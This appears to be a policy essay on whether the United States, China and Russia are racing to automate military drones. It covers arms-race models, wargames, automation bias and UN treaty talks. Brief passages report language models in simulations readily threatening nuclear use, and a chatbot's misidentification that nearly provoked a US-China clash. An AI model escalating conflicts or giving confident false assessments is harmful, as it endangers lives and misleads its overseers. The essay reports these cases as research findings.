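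The table also shows that a few years of growth is weak evidence of an arms race. After three years, states that ignore each other have 24 units each and states in an endless race have 30. Mass production of small drones is only about four years old in Ukraine and Russia, and newer in the United States. The final level is also weak evidence, because a state that ignores its rivals but has a constant push of 20 ends up with 100 units too.

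Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Real governments plan ahead, negotiate and run out of money. The model also assumes that governments know what their rivals have, and it treats arms as a single quantity that builds up over time, whereas armies in Ukraine use up small drones within weeks. It leaves out who chooses the targets, so even a perfect fit would show only that rivals buy more drones because of each other, not that they automate them.

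### China's parade and American programmes

On 3 September 2025, China held a parade in Beijing for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. It displayed stealthy and AI-powered attack drones, a huge underwater drone and four-legged robots, according to DefenseScoop's *China’s military technology parade underscores need for more U.S. deterrents, experts say*. One expert told the outlet China was signalling that it could keep American forces at a distance. QOSHE's *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026) adds that the parade included collaborative combat aircraft. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that the parade had changed American programmes.

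China's Victory Day parade cannot have started most of the American drone programmes, because they came before it. SOFREP's *China’s Victory Day Parade Was a Live-Fire Syllabus for Future War* discusses the Chinese drones alongside two of these programmes, Replicator and the collaborative combat aircraft. Hicks had announced Replicator two years before the parade, and the Air Force had chosen the makers of its first two collaborative combat aircraft in April 2024. Hegseth signed the memorandum on cheap drones in July 2025, also before the parade.

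The parade may still have made American plans bigger or faster. Two months later, the Army said it aimed to buy a million drones, and in April 2026 the Pentagon asked for a vast increase in the budget of its autonomous warfare group. By then American troops were also fighting Iran's Shaheds. The parade is more likely than that war to have influenced the request, because the Pentagon does much of its budget work the previous autumn and the war began only weeks before the request. But officials may have added the increase late, since most of it depended on a special bill. Ukraine was an influence throughout, and Hegseth cited it as a reason in his memorandum before the parade.

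The evidence would be convincing if a programme's numbers, schedule or design had changed because of a particular weapon at the parade. The public papers on Autonomous Warfare Command don't show such a change, although classified papers might.

China may also have been following the United States. It displayed its collaborative combat aircraft 17 months after the US Air Force chose manufacturers for its own, though the Chinese designers must have started before the Air Force made its choice. ISW finds that China's large drones resemble the Reaper and that Chinese military writers often cite American operations as examples of successful drone warfare.

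### False alarms

A government chooses which weapons to show in its parades, and viewers can easily overestimate the forces it has. The United States similarly overestimated Soviet missile forces in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly out of fear of the gap.

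In Richardson's model, a state with k = 0.1 that believes its rival has 500 missiles adds 50 a year in response. If it knew the rival had only 20, it would add two. Overestimating a rival's arsenal can therefore drive an arms race, and the rival may see the buildup and start building more missiles itself.

Drones are harder to count accurately than missiles because satellites cannot see inside warehouses, and China's alleged order for almost a million of them could prove to be another false alarm. Quality is just as hard to judge. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the United States ahead overall but quotes a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may lead in AI for drone swarms. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says there are so many statistics on AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". It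 interprets the mixed data as showing a US lead.

### Russia's rival is Ukraine

Russia reacts far more visibly to Ukraine than to the United States or China. Its Unmanned Systems Forces, its Svod software and its jet-powered Gerans can each be explained as a response to something Ukraine did. American technology also affects Russian decisions, but mostly when Ukraine uses it.

Defence minister Andrei Belousov reportedly told Putin that the situation was "critical" because Ukraine had more drones and a new generation of equipment that Russian forces were largely unprepared to counter. The Public's *Ukrainian drones have changed the course of the war* attributes this account to the Institute for the Study of War, which could not confirm it. If the account is accurate, it is strong evidence that Russia is reacting to Ukraine, because a minister has less reason to exaggerate an enemy's strength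 in private than in public, although Belousov might have been asking for money, which would give him a reason to exaggerate.

Russia once had wider ambitions for AI. According to Dubow, Putin said in 2017 that "whoever leads in AI will rule the world" and then spent billions on the technology. But Russia has fallen behind in the most advanced AI models and has done better with narrow military uses. The programs that reached the battlefield mostly helped drones survive Ukrainian jamming, a more immediate problem for Russia than American or Chinese research.

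Russia and Ukraine look more like they are in an arms race than any two of the three big powers do. Both have expanded their drone forces extremely fast, and ISW describes a cycle in which drones led to more jamming and jamming led to drones that could get around it. But armies at war would buy as many useful weapons as they could whether or not the enemy was buying them too, so the types of weapon they choose are better evidence that they are reacting to each other than the quantities are.

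If Russia's build-up depends only on the war in Ukraine, Richardson's model no longer predicts an endless three-way race. For example, if the war kept Russia at 100 units while the United States and China reacted to Russia and to each other, those two would settle at 200 units each, twice as many as if Russia had no arms.

### What China takes from the war

China is also reacting to the war in Ukraine, by studying it. In the CSIS study *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) trace how Chinese analysts spot new weapons and tactics on the battlefield and how the military then uses them. They examined more than 90 Chinese sources from July 2022 to August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *CSIS* (2026). Chinese experts typically write about a new tactic within four months, but the military needs at least a year to bring it into doctrine and practice.

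China can move faster when it feels threatened. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases in Operation Spiderweb. Four and a half months later, Chinese troops practised stopping a similar infiltration. Chinese analysts have paid most attention to this kind of airbase attack and to Ukraine's naval drones, because they study the war mainly from the perspective of a potential target. Chinese companies now advertise lasers and microwave weapons for use against drones. The military has also added fibre-optic FPV drones, which keep a pilot in control, to its exercises.

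This is poor evidence for the fourth premise, which requires China to respond to automated drones with automated drones of its own. But some of the defences may be automated. The Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield* reports that experts at a Chinese police engineering university have recommended combining radar, jamming, lasers and microwaves against swarms. It adds that AI might help to decide which drones to stop first.

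China's interest in swarms began well before the war. ISW cites a study that found a 2009 patent application for swarm technology linked to the Chinese military. In 2021 the military identified swarms as a field in which it could overtake the United States, although its drones were generally worse. This is good evidence that competition with the United States influenced Chinese research, but it is not evidence that China was responding to an American swarm, since the military was interested in swarms as a chance to get ahead.

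AI-enabled swarms have been used little in the war in Ukraine, yet Chinese writers cite the war to argue for them. A March 2026 article in PLA Daily said that AI would let swarms overcome the jamming that disrupts drones in Ukraine. Another article, on Russia's Rubicon centre, praised its results without discussing the cheap drones that produced them. ISW thinks that earlier investments and an unwillingness to contradict superiors are distorting the lessons China draws, though it says China's approach may prove better. In Richardson's terms, China's pursuit of swarms reflects the constant push, g, because Chinese planners wanted swarms before they saw what the war would look like. Training FPV pilots in large numbers and giving brigades their own FPV companies would be a clearer response to the war, and ISW suggests watching for both.

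China also has rivals outside this comparison. According to Defense One (2024), India's progress with one-way attack drones alarmed the Chinese military, which has deployed jamming equipment along the Indian border.

### What China and Russia give each other

China and Russia cooperate on some of the weapons they are said to be racing to build. *Shooting Starlink* (Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026) draws on secret documents from Russian-Chinese military forums to describe an exchange of Russian combat experience for Chinese technology, and a joint plan to defeat Starlink, the American satellite network that many drone crews have used. *Authoritarian Learning* calls this a division of labour, in which Russia improvises on the battlefield and China contributes industrial precision.

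Training between China and Russia goes in both directions. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, June 26, 2026* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China had trained about 200 Russian military personnel, mainly in clearing mines and operating drones. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the EU had verified reports that China trained Russians to fight in Ukraine. Beijing called this a "smear". Since 2024, Chinese troops have used lessons from the war in their training, according to ForUA's *Китай готується до власної війни* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist.

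The Russian and Chinese armies also both took part in Centre-2026, an exercise in Russia with more than 47,000 troops from eight countries. Russia said it used over 500 drones there, including the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. Chinese state media described swarms that sent target information to ground troops. InternetUA's *Росія навчає Китай застосовувати реактивні дрони, які атакують Україну* (2026), which summarises a report in The Telegraph, presents this as Russia teaching China to use jet-powered drones. Watching Geran launches gives Chinese officers direct knowledge that they would otherwise have to get from publications and intelligence reports, though it does not by itself teach them to run a campaign with the drones.

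The title of Maggard (2026), *A Marriage of Convenience?*, suggests that the partnership between China and Russia has limits, and the subtitle mentions both the promise and the "pitfalls" of joint weapons work. Radio Svoboda's *Россия учит Китай управлять дронами*, by journalists who contributed to Maggard's study, says that it covers a decade of military and technological ties.

Cooperation between China and Russia can speed up automation in both countries, but it also removes the rivalry between them. If each reacts only to the United States, and the United States reacts to both, Richardson's model with the same numbers gives a large build-up that stops at 200 units for the United States and 150 each for China and Russia. The build-up is also large but limited when Russia reacts only to Ukraine.

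### Rivals that supply one another

The Army's goal of a million drones would require 4 million electric motors if every drone had four rotors. The motors need strong magnets, normally rare-earth ones, and China makes around 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets. It also dominates the production of small batteries. Kasapoglu warns in *Ukraine’s Drone War* that Chinese control of sensors, motors, battery cells and rare earths could leave NATO seriously vulnerable in a war.

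In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. In April 2025, Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Since 2019, American law has barred the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese cameras, radios or flight controllers, but the original ban did not cover motors or batteries.

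Chinese parts are even more important in the war in Ukraine, where both armies use them. In June 2025, a spokesperson for Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said that Chinese manufacturers were supplying Russia with engines, navigation systems, optics and processor modules (Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues, *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, 2025). Russia Matters' *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War* (2025) criticises American commentators who mention only the Russian purchases. Companies that sell to both sides are probably doing so mainly for profit.

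Russia's most autonomous drones also depend on American technology. The Molniya that crashed in Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia minicomputer, although Washington bans exports of such electronics to Russia. The ban is hard to enforce because the modules are small and cheap and have many civilian uses, so a trader in another country can buy them and send them to Russia. If controls stopped the supply, Russia could try Chinese processors, though its engineers would have to adapt their software.

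Trade between the rivals does not rule out an arms race. Britain and Germany were major trading partners while building battleships against each other. But China can slow the American build-up by stopping sales of parts, a possibility that Richardson's model leaves out. Washington can similarly slow China's by restricting advanced chips. Each side describes its controls as protection, and each has responded to the other's by trying to make more at home. This part of the rivalry fits the security dilemma well, even though most of the goods are not weapons.

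### Whether the label fits

Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI did not meet Wallace's definition. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. Military spending on AI was also too small to qualify. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and warned that talk of a race could make it more dangerous.

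Wallace's requirement that rivalry cause the growth is also hard to meet, because domestic motives are strong. ThePrint attributes much of the strength of China's drone industry to its commercial market, which rewarded companies for producing in bulk and cutting costs. Military demand played a small part. Some Chinese firms now seem to be looking for military customers without waiting for an order. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found one small company, Xuzhou Shuotai, advertising a module with "autonomous target recognition" for FPV drones, and thinks the company is probably hoping for army contracts. American manufacturers have similar incentives, and members of Congress like having factories in their districts.

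The slow American adoption of military AI is another reason to doubt that the three states are in an arms race. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks that delay the military's use of AI. The White House wants the government to "aggressively adopt" the technology, but bureaucracy can delay a state even when it wants to race.

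Supporters of the label can answer that Scharre was writing about AI before drones came into mass use. Drones are weapons, and armies can count them even if they keep the totals secret. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI is about to reorder military power, and that the United States and Europe must reverse a severe decline in their defence industries. The growth that Russia claims in drone deliveries far exceeds Wallace's thresholds. The Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which is 3.7 percent of its requested $1.5 trillion defence budget and five times the share that Scharre considered too small.

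Most of that money has not arrived. The House committee's $1 billion for the group, its $1.4 billion for counter-drone systems and the roughly $1 billion requested for collaborative combat aircraft total $3.4 billion, about a third of one percent of a $1 trillion budget. This total leaves out research and cheap cruise missiles, and it isn't the same measure as Scharre's, but spending at this level is far from straining the economy to keep up with a rival. China announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defence budget for 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below the rate of an arms race. Outside analysts think China spends more than it announces, and neither total shows how much is spent on drones.

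The United States and China are in a security dilemma that could become an arms race in drones. This could become more likely if Congress approves the $55 billion or if reliable evidence emerges that China is buying small drones by the million. Russia is in a separate contest with Ukraine and buys from China rather than competing with it.

The fourth premise is about automation, though, and states can race to buy drones that people still fly. Scharre describes how a race in automation might work. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if those decisions were bad. If speed wins battles, each state has to automate to keep up, and none gains a lasting advantage. The new American targeting doctrine is reportedly based on similar reasoning.

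The known cases of target selection in Ukraine do not follow that pattern. Ukraine's reported test in 2024 came before the known Russian cases, so Ukraine was not copying those. The test became public only in June 2026, so Russia was probably not copying it either. Both armies faced jamming and seem to have reached the same solution separately. CSIS's advice that the United States experiment with full autonomy because of Russia fits the premise better.

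## Whether automated drones make crises more dangerous

The known cases of automated target selection come from a war that had already lasted years. American and Chinese armed drones would probably first meet in peacetime, over waters that both countries patrol. The main question there is whether the drones make a war more likely to start.

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. In such a crisis, according to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, war comes only if a government deliberately chooses it. Imagine a leader who expects to lose 40 ships in a war if her own side strikes first, 100 if the rival does, and none if neither attacks. If the probability that the rival is about to attack is p, waiting costs her 100 × p ships on average. Striking first saves ships only if:

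p > loss after striking first / loss after the rival strikes first = 40/100

She would have to be more than 40 percent sure that an attack was coming. If she would lose only 50 ships by waiting, she would have to be more than 80 percent sure, and the crisis would be much more stable.

Drones can raise or lower these numbers. Thousands of small drones spread over trucks and warehouses are hard to destroy in one blow, so their owner is under less pressure to strike first. But Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb showed that cheap drones can also do great damage to an unprepared enemy, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Horowitz considers whether drones could create the same problem for nuclear forces by following the trucks that carry a rival's missiles. He doubts that this would work, because the attacker would have to track all the trucks at once and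 hit them before they moved.

People who think automated drones endanger peace usually worry about other dangers. Leaders may use force more readily when they risk less by doing so, automated forces may react faster than leaders can intervene, and rivals may rush to field weapons without testing them enough.

### After someone shoots down a drone

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have reacted more strongly to the jet partly because it was the second incident. To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran a set of wargames that differed only in the aircraft.

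The 28 players, all with military experience, formed seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for an American commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

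The four drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force, but none recommended military strikes. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". All three other teams recommended strikes on Katunian targets, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

There were only seven games, but all three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of the aircraft, the chance that they would be the three assigned the crewed aircraft was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of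 a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

All the wargame players were on the American side and had no live opponent, and the drone was unarmed and remotely piloted. The results therefore show how American officers might react to losing a drone, but provide little evidence about how a state would react if a drone killed its sailors.

Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders send drones on missions they would not risk a crew on, and in another wargame he found that players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. The risk of war therefore depends on both how often clashes occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If drones made clashes four times as frequent but each was a fifth as likely to escalate, the risk would fall by 20 percent. If clashes became six times as frequent instead, it would rise by 20 percent. No one has good estimates of either number for the United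 States and China.

Lin-Greenberg expects states to respond more forcefully once repeated drone losses begin to weaken their operations. A state with few drones would reach that point sooner, so large fleets could make crises safer in this respect.

### Decisions at machine speed

Horowitz, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania and has worked at the Pentagon, argues that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Fast weapons could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even before they are used, because a government that fears losing within hours may make risky arrangements in advance, such as planning to launch nuclear missiles as soon as it detects an attack or letting local commanders decide when to use them.

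Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and nuclear war plans already account for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly. Software that detects an attack sooner could give leaders more time to think. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If so, China may be under more pressure to take such risks than the United States or Russia, because it has far fewer warheads.

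*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) retells a 2019 thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy has an automated weapon during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Kennedy programs it to fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the American blockade line. The threat would be very believable, because Soviet leaders could not hope that Kennedy would lose his nerve at the last minute. But Kennedy would also be unable to make exceptions like the one he made in the real crisis, when he let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through.

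Two automated forces might also provoke each other. Paul Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes. If each side's weapons took five seconds to respond, there could be 60 rounds of attack and reply in the ten minutes it might take to get two presidents on the telephone. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no one has the authority to halt the weapons of two rival states.

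### RAND's wargame

In 2020, RAND, an American research organisation, published a wargame meant to test whether this could happen. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives a move-by-move account of the game.

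On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then tried to keep Japanese civilian ships in port with submarines and drones, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the aircraft. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

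Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that "the machines escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Japanese account, misunderstanding seems to have done more damage than speed. The strange blockade confused the Americans, and China seems to have thought that attacking empty ships and aircraft carried little risk. After losing only machines, people on the American and Japanese side decided to sink the submarine.

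RAND's researchers compared mixtures of people and machines and judged escalation least likely when people made the decisions and mostly machines were in harm's way, as on the American and Japanese side. They thought it most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in harm's way, as on the Chinese side. But the safer mixture also left the United States and Japan reacting to Chinese moves. A military that read only this result might decide to automate more. The findings come from one game, and RAND called the study exploratory.

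### Newer wargames

In autumn 2025, Keating took part in a game about Taiwan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Policy staff and China specialists played senior Chinese officers, who had to decide whether to switch on a system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The system had been right 95 percent of the time in tests. All the groups required a person to approve each shot and kept that rule however bad the crisis became. In the next part of the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed some of the people on board.

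The malfunction appears to have been scripted, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' caution is more informative, because they kept control despite pressure to automate and a system that was said to be reliable. Real officers who were losing ships might choose differently.

Other researchers have let language models play the leaders. Keating reports a King's College London study, published in February 2026, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were very ready to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Other studies have found that suitable instructions make the models more restrained. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose. League and Dawson (2026), in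 *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and argue that no one yet knows why such players escalate. These studies matter for governments that ask chatbots for strategic advice, but they have little to do with drones, whose software has the narrower job of telling one ship from another.

### Trusting the machine too much

A person who has to approve every attack can prevent mistakes only by sometimes disagreeing with the software. In spring 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified materials on board. The military believed the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, according to *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026). A source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war" (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn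 of AI warfare risk*). Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the episode shows the limits of relying on a human in the loop.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The Patriot crew may have shown this bias in 2003 when it accepted its software's mistake about the British Tornado, although it had little other information to go on.

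Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice from an AI program or a human analyst. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of partly or completely hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

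People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20 percent among those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with some knowledge, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge are overconfident in AI, while those who learn more come to understand its limits. People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst.

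These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure automation bias alone. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were poor at the task. In untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment is better evidence for training operators in how AI fails than for any estimate of how often a trained officer would approve a bad target.

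### Trading safety for speed

Competition could also put unreliable weapons into service. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of this. It describes teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone.

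Suppose team A is ahead of team B by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. B can win by choosing a level just below 0.4, which gives it an almost 40 percent chance of a safe victory. If B considers a safe victory by A only half as good as its own, letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to B. B therefore does better by cutting its safety and overtaking. To stay ahead, A has to choose a lower level:

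highest safety A can afford = A's lead / B's dislike of losing = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4

The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. If B thought that A's victory would be as bad as a disaster, B's dislike of losing would be 1. A's safety level could then be at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. Adding more teams can also make the race more dangerous.

Weapons do not fit this model very well. The model has one finish line and one winner, while militaries buy new drones every year and can correct their mistakes. In the model, a team also gains from carelessness until the disaster happens. A military that buys an unreliable weapon finds out earlier, because its drones miss, crash or hit its own troops. Horowitz makes this objection, writing that "militaries want their systems to work". He adds that the difficulty of proving AI reliable is one of the main things slowing its adoption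 by the American military.

A military in a hurry has much stronger reasons to fix failures that waste its own weapons than failures that harm other people. A drone that misses a tank is a loss to its owner, but when Russia's Molniya hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, it killed three Ukrainians and Russia lost a cheap aircraft. The model therefore fits best where outsiders suffer from the failure, or where the failure is too rare to appear in tests. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* also warns that militaries could adopt AI too eagerly and escalate a conflict by accident. One of its examples is the use of autonomous boats to deceive an opponent in the South China Sea.

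### A lost drone group over the Taiwan Strait

An imagined case shows how these dangers could combine. China is holding a large exercise around Taiwan, and the United States fears that it is preparing to invade. Eight armed American drones are searching part of the strait for landing ships when jamming cuts their radio links. They keep searching, mistake a civilian ferry for a landing ship and attack it, killing 30 people. China takes this for the start of a war and fires on American ships, whose automated defences and drones fire back.

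Drones losing contact with their operators is the best-supported step in the argument. Jamming breaks drone links every day in Ukraine, and China would have strong reasons to use it.

The next step is much more doubtful, because the drones could attack without a link to an operator only if someone had already allowed it. American officials would have had to approve a weapon that selects its own targets, and a commander would have had to use it before any war had begun. Russia and Ukraine have probably let drones select targets, but only while fighting each other. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind. The players in the Hoover game refused to give up human approval even for defensive fire.

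If the drones did have permission, a mistake would be quite likely. Suppose the search area contains ten landing ships and 190 other vessels, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will recognise nine or ten of the landing ships but also mistake nine or ten of the other vessels for landing ships, so about half of its targets will be wrong. If China is only holding an exercise and has sent no landing ships, all of its targets will be wrong. The Chinese military also carries troops on civilian ferries, which would make identification harder still. Real cases of misidentification include the Patriot deaths and the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship's cargo, although neither involved a drone.

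The evidence is mixed on whether China would retaliate. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams that lost a crew wanted to strike back, and Wong said the first deaths in RAND's game "really raised the temperature". But those teams were planning for the United States, and China has shown restraint after real accidents. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died after colliding with an American spy plane, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). China released the American crew after 11 days. Both incidents caused diplomatic crises, but neither led to fighting.

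A crisis might be harder to settle if it began with an attack by drones that had lost contact with their operators. In 1999 and 2001, American officials quickly learned what their own forces had done. With the links down, they might first hear about the attack on the ferry from China, and they could not promise that the other drones would stop. China might not believe an explanation that arrived an hour late.

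The final step, in which automated forces fight each other faster than leaders can stop them, is conjecture. It has never happened between two militaries. The evidence for it is RAND's game and comparisons with events such as the flash crash.

### Losses without deaths

Lin-Greenberg thinks drones can make crises safer. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from tense peace to all-out nuclear war. In a book quoted by Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A state can show that it is serious by sending a drone into disputed airspace, and its rival can show the same by shooting the drone down. Because no one has died, both governments can stop there without looking weak.

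The United States has several times refrained from airstrikes after losing a drone. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing. In 2023, Russian pilots forced an American Reaper drone to crash into the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers some further reassurance, finding that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals was unlikely to affect how people perceived the risk of escalation.

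RAND's game is a reason not to rely on this too much. China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft were the kind of limited move that Lin-Greenberg describes, but together they led the other side to kill a submarine crew. The players also set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, but such signals can fail. When the United States and Japan made their missile defences fully autonomous during an exercise, China only watched. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

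Software that selects targets adds little to the benefits Lin-Greenberg describes. A government can accept losing a drone because no one is on board, whether a person or software chooses its targets. When a person chooses them, the rival can be more confident that an attack was intended and that the government behind it can call off the next one.

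## Why agreed limits are hard to reach

The United States, China and Russia would have less to fear in a crisis if people kept choosing the targets. An agreement to ensure this would also weaken the American argument that competitors may force the United States to build autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the three governments had a chance to start negotiating such an agreement. Russia and the United States opposed doing so, and China's position is too vague to show whether it wanted negotiations to begin.

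### Positions and votes

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

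No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. Support for them has barely changed. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed with 166 votes, the following year's resolution received 164, and a committee vote in October 2026 had 163 in favor.

Russia has voted against these resolutions every year since 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the resolution's goal unacceptable. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports Russia's argument that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations put human control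 first but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", as quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Russia took this position before Ukraine reported the V2U in February 2025, so it was not simply protecting a drone it had already fielded.

The United States has changed sides. Computer Weekly does not list it among the states that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained, but it voted no in 2025 and 2026, both times alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Its reason is clear from the debate over a broader resolution on military AI, which it supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. The American delegation feared a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). This objection is to international rules on AI in general and would apply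 even if the Pentagon owned very few drones. For weapons, the United States relies on the existing laws of war and on its own Directive 3000.09, which it can change without other countries' agreement.

China abstained in 2023 and 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It was not among the five states that voted no in 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry has said that states should agree on a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", without specifying those conditions.

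China's definition also leaves very little to ban. In its papers for the expert talks, China describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, runs without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself new behaviour beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording suggests, even a V2U with no radio would probably fall outside the definition, because it looks for particular kinds of object and does not learn in flight, although nobody can stop it after launch. China can therefore support a ban and keep buying every drone it is known to be developing.

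### What the review conference decided

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group finished a three-year mandate by agreeing on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

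The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates had to meet informally all week. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes this in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

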